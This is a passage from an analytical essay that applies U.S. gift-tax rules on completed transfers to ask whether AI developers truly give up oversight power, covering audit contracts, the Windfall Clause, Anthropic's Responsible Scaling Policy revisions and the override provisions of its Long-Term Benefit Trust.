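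Suppose the mother and her whole family agree to end the trust and return the shares to her. Even if the document calls the trust "irrevocable", whether they can do this depends on the state. In North Carolina they can do it themselves. In Maine they would have to persuade a judge that the son and grandchildren are better off without $10 million of shares, and in Illinois the trust's purpose might prevent it.

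Requiring every beneficiary's consent gives less protection to those who can't speak for themselves, such as unborn grandchildren. North Carolina lets a court appoint a guardian to represent them. The guardian has a duty to protect their interests but, unlike them, loses no money by consenting.

A trustee can also change a trust's terms by "decanting" it, which means using the power to make payments from the trust to move its property into a new trust with different terms. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Trust Decanting Act* (2015) gives this power to a trustee or other fiduciary "other than a settlor", so a mother who set up a trust and acted as her own trustee couldn't use it. But if the bank is the trustee, she could suggest decanting, and it may agree if she has the power to dismiss it.

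The act limits what the bank could do. If an ascertainable standard restricts the bank's power to make payments, the new trust must give each beneficiary substantially the same interest as the old one. The Uniform Law Commission (2023) explained in testimony on the act that a trustee can't decant to change its own pay unless every beneficiary consents or a court approves.

A trust document can also appoint a protector, a person other than the trustee who can supervise the trustee or change the trust. Section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code allows the document to give such a person the power to direct changes to the trust or to end it. If the mother appointed herself protector with unrestricted power to change the beneficiaries, she would have made no completed gift of the shares. If an independent protector held the power and she couldn't remove him, the gift would be complete even though he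 could rewrite the whole trust.

A protector whom she can dismiss is the intermediate case. The 1995 ruling covers only trustees, but its reasoning seems to extend to a protector who is independent of her and owes a duty to the beneficiaries. If the document frees the protector from that duty, the main argument of *Wall* no longer applies.

### One transfer, three taxes

Someone who gives away shares but keeps the right to vote them may pay gift tax because he has parted with them, yet still be treated as their owner for estate tax when he dies. Income tax rules can produce a third result.

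The phrase about "actual command" that Justice Cardozo quoted in the Guggenheim case came from *Corliss v. Bowers*, a 1930 Supreme Court income-tax case. A man had put a fund in trust to pay income to his wife for life and then pass to their children, and he kept the power to cancel the trust. The court held that he still had to pay income tax on what the trustees paid his wife, because he could have stopped the payments whenever he liked. For gift tax, each payment would be a completed gift to her, even though it also counted as his income.

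In *Helvering v. Clifford* (1940), the Supreme Court went further and treated a husband as the owner of trust property for income tax, even though he could not cancel the trust and had paid gift tax when he set it up. He had declared himself trustee of some securities for five years, with the income going to his wife and the securities then returning to him. The Court treated him as the owner because the trust was short, the money stayed in the household and he kept control of the investments.

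*Clifford* turned on all the circumstances together, so settlors found it hard to predict whether they would be taxed. In 1954 Congress replaced it with a list of specific powers and interests that make the settlor liable for income tax. Under the U.S. Code, nobody now owes tax on a trust's income outside that list "solely on the grounds of his dominion and control", and "dominion and control" is also the test in the gift-tax regulation.

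One item on the list is a chance of getting the property back. If that chance is worth more than 5% of the property when the settlor sets up the trust, the settlor counts as the owner for income tax, and lawyers call the trust a grantor trust. Suppose the mother puts another $10 million of shares in trust for her nephew and his children, and will get them back if she outlives him. An actuary values this chance at $600,000, or 6% of the shares. She has then given away $9.4 million for gift tax but still counts as the owner of all the shares for income tax. If the trustee pays her nephew $400,000 of income this year, he keeps the money and she owes the tax on it.

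Some donors deliberately create a grantor trust. They often do so by keeping a right to swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, according to the estate-planning writer Bridgers (2026) in *Grantor Trusts and Voting Rights*. An equal swap doesn't make the beneficiaries poorer, so the gift is still complete. Lawyers often exclude voting shares from this right, because a donor who could regain the votes through a swap might bring the shares into his taxable estate under section 2036(b).

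The table below gives the position for each tax if the mother keeps one power and nothing else.

| Power the mother keeps | Gift tax when she transfers the shares | Who owes tax on income paid to her son | Estate tax when she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cancel the trust alone | No gift of the shares yet | The mother | The shares count as hers |
| To cancel the whole trust, with her son's consent | Complete gift | Her son | The shares count as hers |
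| To vote the shares, in a company she controls | Complete gift | The mother, unless she must vote as a fiduciary | The shares count as hers |
| To swap the shares, if they carry no votes, for assets of equal value | Complete gift | The mother | The shares do not count as hers |

The First Circuit's *Higgins v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1942) explains how the taxes came to differ. Congress first enacted income and estate taxes, which had different rules about who owned a transferred fund, and then added a gift tax to support both. No definition of a completed gift could therefore match both older taxes. The court thought it "perhaps impossible" for judges to reconcile the three without help from Congress. It followed the estate tax because the Supreme Court had done so in the Sanford case.

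Aldus Higgins set up two trusts in 1920, one for his daughter's family and one for his son's. He could not take the property back, but he could give any of it to any member of that trust's family whenever he chose. In March 1938 he gave up his powers and resigned as trustee. That same day, he gave the trustees much the same freedom to choose among the family members. The IRS demanded $283,362.65 in gift tax.

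Higgins objected that he had given nobody anything in 1938, since each of his relatives could still end up with nothing. The court held that this made no difference, because gift tax falls on what the donor does. A gift is complete for the donor "when he cuts the strings", even if the people who may benefit are no more certain to receive the money than before.

That answer was reasonable for a tax on donors, but it would have been little help to his daughter if she wanted to know whether she could count on the trust to pay for a house, because the trustees could still cut her out even though her father no longer could. Whether a transfer is complete depends on what someone needs to know. When an AI company's trustees choose directors, one person might worry that the founders will take that power back, and another that the trustees will misuse it. They could read the same trust document and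 correctly reach different conclusions about how far to rely on it.

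## The test restated for an AI developer

The gift-tax rules can help judge whether the developer will take back the power it handed over, but not whether the trustees will use it well.

For an AI developer, the rules can be restated as six questions. In these questions, "trustee" means whoever holds the power, whether under a trust deed or an ordinary contract.

1. Can the developer take the power back alone? This is the Guggenheim rule, now in paragraph (c) of the Treasury regulation, and it applies even if the developer has never tried.
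2. If it needs other people's consent, would they lose by giving it? Paragraph (e) disregards the consent of anyone who wouldn't.
3. Can it narrow the power or pass it to someone else? In the Sanford decision this was enough to make a gift incomplete, although the donor could get nothing back for himself.
4. Can it replace, starve or bypass the trustee? *Wall* concerned a right to replace trustees, and *Byrum* a settlor whose votes could affect how much money reached his trust. Tax law has no real equivalent of a bypass. Once a donor has given his shares away they are gone, but a developer can train a new model that the arrangement doesn't cover.
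5. Does a standard that someone outside can enforce limit the powers it has kept? Paragraph (g) excuses a power of this kind if the donor holds it as trustee.
6. Which of the trustee's acts survive revocation? Under paragraph (f), income that has already reached a beneficiary is free of the donor's power.

A transfer is complete if the developer, acting alone or with people who would lose nothing by helping, cannot take the power back, narrow it, move it or make it useless, except within limits that an outsider can enforce. It is incomplete if the developer can do any of these things whenever it likes and leave the trustee with nothing of use. It is partly complete if the trustee would still keep a definite part of the power, such as a year's access. Anyone applying the test should then say which part, because "partly complete" could otherwise mean a week's access or a decade's.

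A complete transfer can still subject a developer to almost no oversight. For example, a developer could give a university an irrevocable right to read its press releases a day early.

### An audit contract with a 30-day exit

A hypothetical developer signs a three-year contract with an audit firm for $3 million a year, paid monthly. The firm may examine every new model before release and question the developer's staff. An examination takes about ten weeks, after which the firm may publish its findings without asking the developer. The developer can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, and the firm keeps its access during those 30 days.

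This transfer is partly complete. On any given day the firm can count on 30 more days of access, much as the beneficiary in the Treasury's example can count on five years of income. The developer also can't take back findings that the firm has already published. But an examination takes more than twice as long as the notice period. If the developer gives notice on the day the firm starts work on a worrying model, the firm will never get far enough to be allowed to publish.

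Each row of the table below changes only one clause of the original contract. Published findings stay published in every version, so the verdicts concern only what the firm can count on from now on.

| Change to the contract | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can end it without notice | Incomplete | The firm can't count on another day of access |
| The notice period is six months | Partly complete: six months' access | The firm has time for two full examinations |
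| The developer's largest investor must agree to the notice | Same as the original | An investor who wants the model released loses nothing by agreeing |
| The developer decides which models the contract covers | Incomplete | It can leave out every new model |
| The firm can publish unfinished findings when the contract ends | Partly complete: 30 days' access and a report on it | Dismissing the firm no longer keeps its work secret |
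| The developer can give notice only if it believes the firm has leaked secrets | Little better than the original | An outsider would struggle to disprove the belief |
| The developer can give notice only if an arbitrator finds that the firm has leaked secrets | Complete for three years, unless the firm agrees to a change | Someone outside applies the standard |

The exception in the last row is large, since the two parties to a contract can normally change it by agreement. The audit firm's interest is in its fee of $3 million a year, which makes it look like a party with a substantial adverse interest. But the developer could offer to keep paying the full fee if the firm examined only its older models, and the firm would lose nothing by accepting. The First Circuit made the same point about Prouty's annuities when it reasoned that a veto protects the interest of the person who holds it,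 and protects other people only when their interests happen to match the holder's.

To close this gap, the developer could give a liability insurer, which has to pay out if the developer's models cause damage, a veto over any change. Weaker audits would raise the insurer's expected losses, so the transfer would now be complete for three years. The developer might still buy the insurer's consent with a higher premium, but the premium would have to cover the insurer's share of the extra risk.

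A charity concerned with AI safety could also be the party whose consent is required. Under gift tax rules, its consent would not count because it has no money in the arrangement, which seems too strict for oversight. A charity that agreed to weaker audits could lose its reputation and its donors, and such losses should count in the question about consent.

The developer could also break the contract, or stop paying and wait for the firm to stop work. Courts usually make a party that breaks a contract pay for the other side's loss rather than carry out the promise. The audit firm's loss is its remaining fees, less whatever it saves by not doing the work. So even with no exit clause, the developer could probably leave in the first month for less than $9 million. A donor who has already transferred shares to the trustee can't get them back this way. How much it would cost a developer to go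 back on an arrangement is therefore a separate question from whether the document allows it.

### Promises with no transferee

A transfer needs a recipient. If a man announces that his daughter will have his shares next year, he has not yet made a gift, so the question of whether it is complete does not arise. Developers often make promises like this to the public. They may well keep these promises, but nobody else has gained the power to enforce them.

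Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be, contained such a promise in its first version, of September 2023. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an account by the outside research group GovAI. The promise was still there in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May. If the company could not yet protect the weights of a dangerous model to the required standard, it would not train other models that were as capable or more so. If temporary measures also failed, it would delete the weights.

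The same document set out how Anthropic could change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, would propose a change, and the board would approve it "in consultation with" the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent was not required. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

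In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it describes its own published safety goals as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks under control, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Anthropic judges whether the evidence is good enough in either case.

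Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for acting. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. And some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic added in the policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, though it said this had not happened yet.

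These are serious reasons, and a policy that nobody could change might have committed the company to something impossible. People may disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word, but it did not take a power back from anyone, because nobody outside the company had ever received the power to order a pause. Anthropic had revised the text four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog in that month's edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

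One clause of the February version does give someone a power. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report behind the decision. That amounts to a veto for the trust over one kind of decision. But the board can amend the policy after only consulting the trust, so the transfer is incomplete. (The trust's power to choose directors might make the board reluctant to do this, but that power does not come from the policy.)

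The company's delay of pretraining, the initial stage of training a model, also has no transferee. In November 2026 its chief executive announced "voluntary and unilateral actions" that the company hopes to "formalize over time" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

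Anthropic chose the standard, decides when it has met that standard, and could start training early without anyone's permission. The delay was more than a promise, though, because part of it had already happened when Amodei announced it, and the company can't get that time back. The delay is some evidence of what Anthropic will give up for safety, but it gives nobody else a say over what happens in January.

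Outsiders can't easily confirm that it was a sacrifice, either. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, someone inside would expose it. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". To provide that, a developer would have to let someone outside check what it was doing, and probably let them object too. That would be a transfer, and the six questions would apply to it.

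A developer can also make a promise about the future to a specific party. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms "bindingly agree" to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example 1% or more of the world's economic output. That threshold would be $1 trillion in a year when the world produced $100 trillion. Each firm would sign a contract with a distributor, which would receive the money and put it to good use, and a formula would determine how much the firm owed. The paper argued that American company law allows directors to sign because the expected cost is low when such profits are so unlikely, and the firm gains goodwill in the meantime.

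Under such a contract, the firm could not cancel the promise on its own, and the formula would leave it little room for judgment. The contract would also have an advantage over the audit contract because it promises money. If the firm refused to pay, a court could order it to pay the exact amount it had promised, whereas an order to pay an auditor's lost fees would not let anyone examine the model.

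The transfer could still fail on two of the six questions. The firm might bypass the contract by earning its profits through an affiliate that never signed. It might also ask the distributor to release it from the contract. A distributor that only passes money on to others loses little of its own by agreeing, and a claim on very unlikely profits might seem to be worth little. If the drafters dealt with both problems, the transfer of profits would be complete, but the contract would not govern how safely the firm earned them.

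### Problems with borrowing a tax rule

A gift's completeness is a poor guide to how far anyone can rely on the donor. The Guggenheim children kept receiving income under an incomplete gift, and a compliant son can give a complete gift straight back to the donor. Someone still has to judge how a developer is likely to act, because the six questions show only what it is free to do.

Some of the tax rules also exist for reasons unrelated to reliance. The Sanford decision rests mainly on the estate tax, which has no counterpart in AI oversight. The question about passing the power to someone else therefore has to rely on Justice Stone's lesser argument, that a beneficiary might pay the tax and then lose the property. That argument applies to AI oversight too, because a customer who trusts a developer because a strict auditor examines its models loses something if the developer can give the job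 to a lenient one.

The test for AI should probably be stricter than the tax rule on replacing trustees. The tax rule depends on each new trustee owing a duty to the beneficiaries, but an audit firm normally owes its duty to the client that pays it. A developer that can replace its auditor at will has therefore kept much more control than Helen Wall did.

The donor is also harder to identify. A company acts through its board, and its founders, managers and stockholders may want different things. The Tax Court treated the Pleet brothers as no check on each other, and the same approach works for a company if "the developer" means everyone who would gain from removing the overseer. A founder and an investor who both want a blocked model released would then count as one donor.

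Tax law helps less when these people change. An investor who would suffer from weaker oversight can sell her shares to someone who would profit from it. The transfer might then go from complete to incomplete without any change to the document.

A purpose trust raises a different difficulty because it depends on an enforcer rather than on beneficiaries who can sue. If nobody has both the right to sue and a reason to, a standard in the trust document does not limit the developer's powers. The six questions still apply in that case, but they lead to harsher judgments. It may be hard to tell how much harsher, because an enforcer can hold the post for years before anyone learns whether they would sue.

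The most serious difference between a gift and a transfer of oversight is probably that a gift enriches someone else, whereas oversight restrains the giver. The lack of enrichment isn't itself the problem, because under paragraph (a) of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), gift tax does not necessarily depend on how much the recipient gains. It can apply to a transfer that leaves the recipient little richer.

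Once a donor has transferred her shares, the bank needs nothing more from her. A developer under oversight, however, keeps the models, the computers and the staff, and the overseer can do its job only if the developer keeps sending files, answering questions and holding back releases when told to. Byrum is the closest match among the tax cases, since his trust owned its shares irrevocably but received almost no dividends for years while he controlled the companies. An auditor with an irrevocable contract could be in much the same position if the developer took a month to answer each email.

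## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power to choose directors

The power Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust is mostly the power to choose directors. The trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law, owns the company's only Class T share. The share brings in no money and carries no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

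If the trustees learned that Anthropic would release a model in three weeks, and they thought the model was dangerous, they couldn't order the company to stop. Anthropic's filing for its public offering denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could give advice and urge the directors they chose to oppose the release. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who seemed more likely to agree. But the new directors would have to make up their own minds, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose, whoever elected them.

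### A majority on paper

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023 and phased in the trust's power. The trust planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Zach Stein-Perlman's June 2024 account of the company's charter for AI Lab Watch. From November 2024 the trust could elect three of the five directors. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement.

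That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled his seat on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed the board. The trust had chosen three of the six directors then serving on the seven-seat board. The other three included the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a release, the trust's side would have lost. The trust was in this position because the trustees had left a seat empty, not because anyone had taken power from them.

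The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. They have changed quickly. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, as Anthropic (2026) announced. He is not among the four trustees named that October by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They were:

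- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before Anthropic filed for its offering. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a reason to doubt how well the trust would use its power, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic can take that power back.

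### Shares for the founders and the staff

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special share for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company sold stock to the public two months later. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

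The founders jointly own a company that holds the only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. The public bought Class A shares, which have the remaining 49.9% of the votes. According to the filing, these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

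If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

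Employees other than the co-founders get a third special class of shares, Class E. It has no economic rights, and Anthropic says on the front of the filing that its holders vote "only on certain limited matters". Anthropic does not list these matters there, but they may well include the trust.

### How the override has changed

Anthropic has always had a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), John Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could act alone, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees.

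Anthropic included the failsafe partly to protect stockholders and partly because it saw the trust as an experiment. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the company gained experience and its more powerful technology increased the need for commitment. That is a reasonable plan, since changes to an untested institution are easiest to justify in its early years. But Morley and colleagues described the plan without giving numbers.

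Stein-Perlman found some of the rules for changing the trust's rights in the charter. Until November 2025, holders of 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's share, could approve a change. So could the founders, the investors from the early Series A funding round and the holders of the other voting preferred stock, if a simple majority of the shares in each group voted for it. From November 2025, the first route required 85% of the voting power, and the second required 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A shares and 75% of the other preferred shares.

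By either route, 75% of the directors also had to approve the change, which meant four people on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of its appointees would have had to vote to weaken it. The trustees might also have been able to remove wavering directors before the vote.

According to loops, however, nothing in the September 2026 charter lets other stockholders override the trust, and turning the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Loops therefore presumed that the failsafe is in the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trust.

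The accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the charter, which defines what the Class T share can do, from the trust agreement, which determines who controls the body that owns the share. Stockholders could gain control of the share by rewriting the trust agreement, without changing the share itself. The 2023 failsafe could therefore have survived alongside a charter that contained no override. Stein-Perlman suspected this in 2024. He wrote that Anthropic's talk of supermajorities was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, where one route needed only simple majorities, but that it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

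Mowshowitz, who read the public offering filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", but he states this briefly, without giving the number of votes they would need. Other descriptions of the employees' votes are consistent with his reading but don't prove it. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

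These descriptions would be consistent if changing the trust required both the founders' votes and a separate employee vote. This is only an inference, and Mowshowitz's conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed.

| Version | What it took to change or end the trust's power |
|---|---|
| Public description, 2023 | A supermajority of stockholders, rising over time |
| Earlier charter, until November 2025 | 75% of the voting power, or majorities of three groups of stockholders; also 75% of the directors |
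| Earlier charter, from November 2025 | 85% of the voting power, or 75%, 50% and 75% of the three groups; also 75% of the directors |
| Charter of September 2026 | To convert the Class T share: the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes |
| After the November 2026 offering | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading; threshold unconfirmed |

If Mowshowitz is right, the override also serves a different purpose from the one Anthropic gave in 2023, which was to protect stockholders. Most stockholders now have almost no say, and the people who could use the override are those who run the company and work there.

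The trust agreement was not public on 7 October 2026. Loops noted that the trust had no duty to file it, but thought the offering might make it public. Later that month, Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It is not clear that the trust agreement was one of them.

### Can Anthropic take the power back alone?

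Anthropic's managers can't, and under the earlier charter neither could its board, because a change to the trust's rights needed stockholders' votes as well.

The founders also count as part of the "donor" because they would gain from removing the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, their 50.1% of the general vote is not enough to remove it, because they still need the employees' support.

The founders' special share would not have been enough under the old thresholds either. If Anthropic had applied the old 85% rule to the new general vote, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes on top of that share. Under the 75% rule, they would have needed about half. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so they could have supplied some of those votes themselves.

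The answer to the first question is therefore no, which makes the trust a much stronger commitment than an audit contract that can be ended on 30 days' notice. It is harder to tell whether the people whose help the founders need have any reason to refuse it.

### Who would lose by agreeing?

Most investors would lose little or nothing by agreeing to end the trust, so they lack a substantial adverse interest. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Broadcom gains from all three arrangements if Anthropic grows quickly. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If the trust's directors blocked a profitable model, either company would probably be better off without the trust.

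An investor might still want a strict overseer, because an AI disaster could make the shares worthless. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much the company harms other people, and they can sell their shares. So their interests match the public's only for risks that would hurt the company about as badly as they would hurt everyone else. The offering also left outside investors with little power. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N stock, which has no vote unless the law requires one.

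The founders have more reason than investors to want the trust gone. If the Class T share disappeared, the seats it fills would presumably go to a general stockholder vote. The founders have 50.1% of that vote, so they could choose the whole board.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. If the trust's directors blocked a model and the share price fell by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2.1 billion. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but a founder who had already done so would lose about $430 million, which is still a large temptation.

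A donor can also give shares away and keep the right to vote them. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes shares held by two charities, much as Milliken Byrum voted the shares in his children's trust.

The founders set up the trust and may sincerely want it to restrain them, and abolishing it during a dispute would embarrass them badly. But gift tax ignores a donor's good intentions because intentions can change, and founders who wanted to be restrained in 2023 may feel differently when the trust stops something they believe in.

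The employees are the remaining group, and on Mowshowitz's reading they matter most. Their Class E shares have no economic value, so their financial interest comes from any ordinary stock or options they own. Those holdings give them much the same reason as investors to dislike a blocked release. Income-tax law also presumes that a settlor's employees will do what the settlor wants, which is another reason to doubt their independence.

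That presumption seems too harsh for thousands of voting employees, as opposed to one employee serving as trustee. Some of them presumably chose Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. If they approved the end of the trust, they could lose the purpose of their work, the respect of colleagues elsewhere, and perhaps their confidence in their managers. Such losses ought to count for the same reason that a safety charity's loss of reputation ought to. If the founders tried to abolish the trust to release a model that many of the staff thought dangerous, the employees' vote could well stop them.

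The employees' vote would be a much weaker check if the staff agreed with the founders. The trustees might block a model because of a danger that people inside the company had got used to, or thought their own safety work had solved. The people who built the model would then be voting on whether to keep the body that had blocked it. The company also decides whom it hires and dismisses, so it has some influence over who gets to vote. The employees' interest is adverse enough to make the override slow and awkward, but it can't be relied on when a release is popular inside the company.

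Under the September charter, nobody could convert the Class T share unless the trust agreed. Anthropic has deliberately chosen trustees who have no money at stake, and for that reason the tax regulation would disregard the protection their consent provides.

The tax rule leads to the wrong result when applied to oversight here. Trustees who own no stock gain nothing when the company releases a profitable model, so they are more likely than investors to refuse consent. They would also lose their position and some of their reputation by giving up their oversight. A requirement for their consent should therefore count as a real restraint on everybody else, unless somebody can first change who the trustees are.

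### Can Anthropic narrow the power or pass it on?

A right to reduce the trust's share of the board, or to give that share to someone more agreeable, would be the equivalent of Sanford's power to change his beneficiaries.

The simplest way of shrinking it won't work. Anthropic can't outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats, because the filing gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, however many there are. (The same wording means that an empty seat can cost the trust its working majority, as it did in May.)

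An agreement that outsiders have not seen could limit the trust more seriously. Loops infers from the charter that the trust is a party to a "Voting Agreement" and points out that this agreement might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. It might equally contain nothing of interest. If it does restrict their choice, Anthropic gave the trust less power from the start than the charter suggests.

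According to KSL, the filing also requires directors to keep following the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if the Class T share ceases to exist or passes to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. This protects the company's stated purpose but does little for the trust, because the directors would interpret that purpose and the new owner of the share would choose most of them.

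### Can it replace, starve or bypass the trustees?

Anthropic seems to have less control over who serves as trustee than Helen Wall had. The trustees elect one another, and nothing in the public descriptions of the trust lets the company dismiss them. The one-year terms are the weak point, because a trustee who annoys the founders needs a few colleagues to re-elect them within the year, and the founders have plenty of chances to talk to those colleagues. Longer terms would leave less room for such pressure.

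The trustees rely on Anthropic for most of what they know about its models. A company that wanted to weaken them could tell them less, or tell them later, without changing any document. It could also influence which board candidates they hear about. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so its nominating committee needn't be independent, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. The trustees don't have to follow the committee's suggestions, but there are few of them, they serve one-year terms, and most have other demanding jobs.

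Bypassing the trust is harder than bypassing an auditor. A developer can leave a new model out of an audit contract, but the board oversees everything the company does, so a majority of the board covers every future model. The obvious way around the trust would be to move the models or control of the company elsewhere, but the charter requires notice to the trust before some transfers of models and before a change in voting control. In the version that Stein-Perlman read, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. Five days is not long for trustees to find a lawyer, call a meeting and instruct or replace directors, though a sale that large would rarely come as a surprise.

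### Does an enforceable standard limit the override?

A limit as definite as the schooling clause in the mother's trust would allow the override only under a specific condition, such as a judge finding that the trustees had taken bribes.

No public account of the override contains such a limit. In 2023, a large enough supermajority could act for any reason. According to KSL, the 2026 filing says that its provisions for such changes are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Circumstances always change, so a court could not enforce this as a limit.

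Enforcement of the trust has a similar gap. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. Members of the public could not sue trustees who became too timid. The company and those stockholders could, but they would mostly benefit from the timidity and would be much more likely to sue trustees who were too strict.

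### What would survive?

If the founders and employees ended the trust, the directors it had chosen might stay until the next election. Any decision those directors had already made would stand until the board reversed it. If they had delayed a release by four months, a reversal could not recover that time.

More of the trust's influence would remain after the founders' share lapses. If the three-year terms apply to the directors the trust chose, those elected most recently could stay for almost three years after the trust lost its power. A new majority might form sooner, because roughly a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Someone who captured the trust could benefit from the same delay, since the directors it had already chosen would be just as hard to remove.

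### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman raised this possibility in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, before he had seen the charter. He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that outsiders could not check, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He also worried that stockholders might subvert the trust by using their right to enforce it.

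He later softened two of these points. In a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that an independent person had told him the enforcement right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules, though he remained somewhat suspicious. After looking further into who owned Anthropic's stock, he tentatively found the charter's thresholds "super reasonable". He still could not see the trust agreement, which he expected to give the stockholders most of their power over the trust.

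The trust now has some power, since it has appointed directors. No public account suggests that the chief executive, an outside investor or a hostile buyer, acting alone, could take that power away, so the transfer looks complete as far as each of them is concerned.

The transfer may not be complete against the founders. If they can end the trust for any reason with the employees' votes, the transfer is incomplete in every dispute where most employees take their side. If the trustees must also agree, and nobody else can replace the trustees, the transfer is complete against the founders too. Which is true depends on a few clauses whose contents Anthropic knows.

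The easiest remedy is for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, as loops urged. Stein-Perlman suggested that if the company has good reasons to keep the trust agreement private, it could let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether they had any big concerns.

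## The OpenAI Foundation and the power to stop a release

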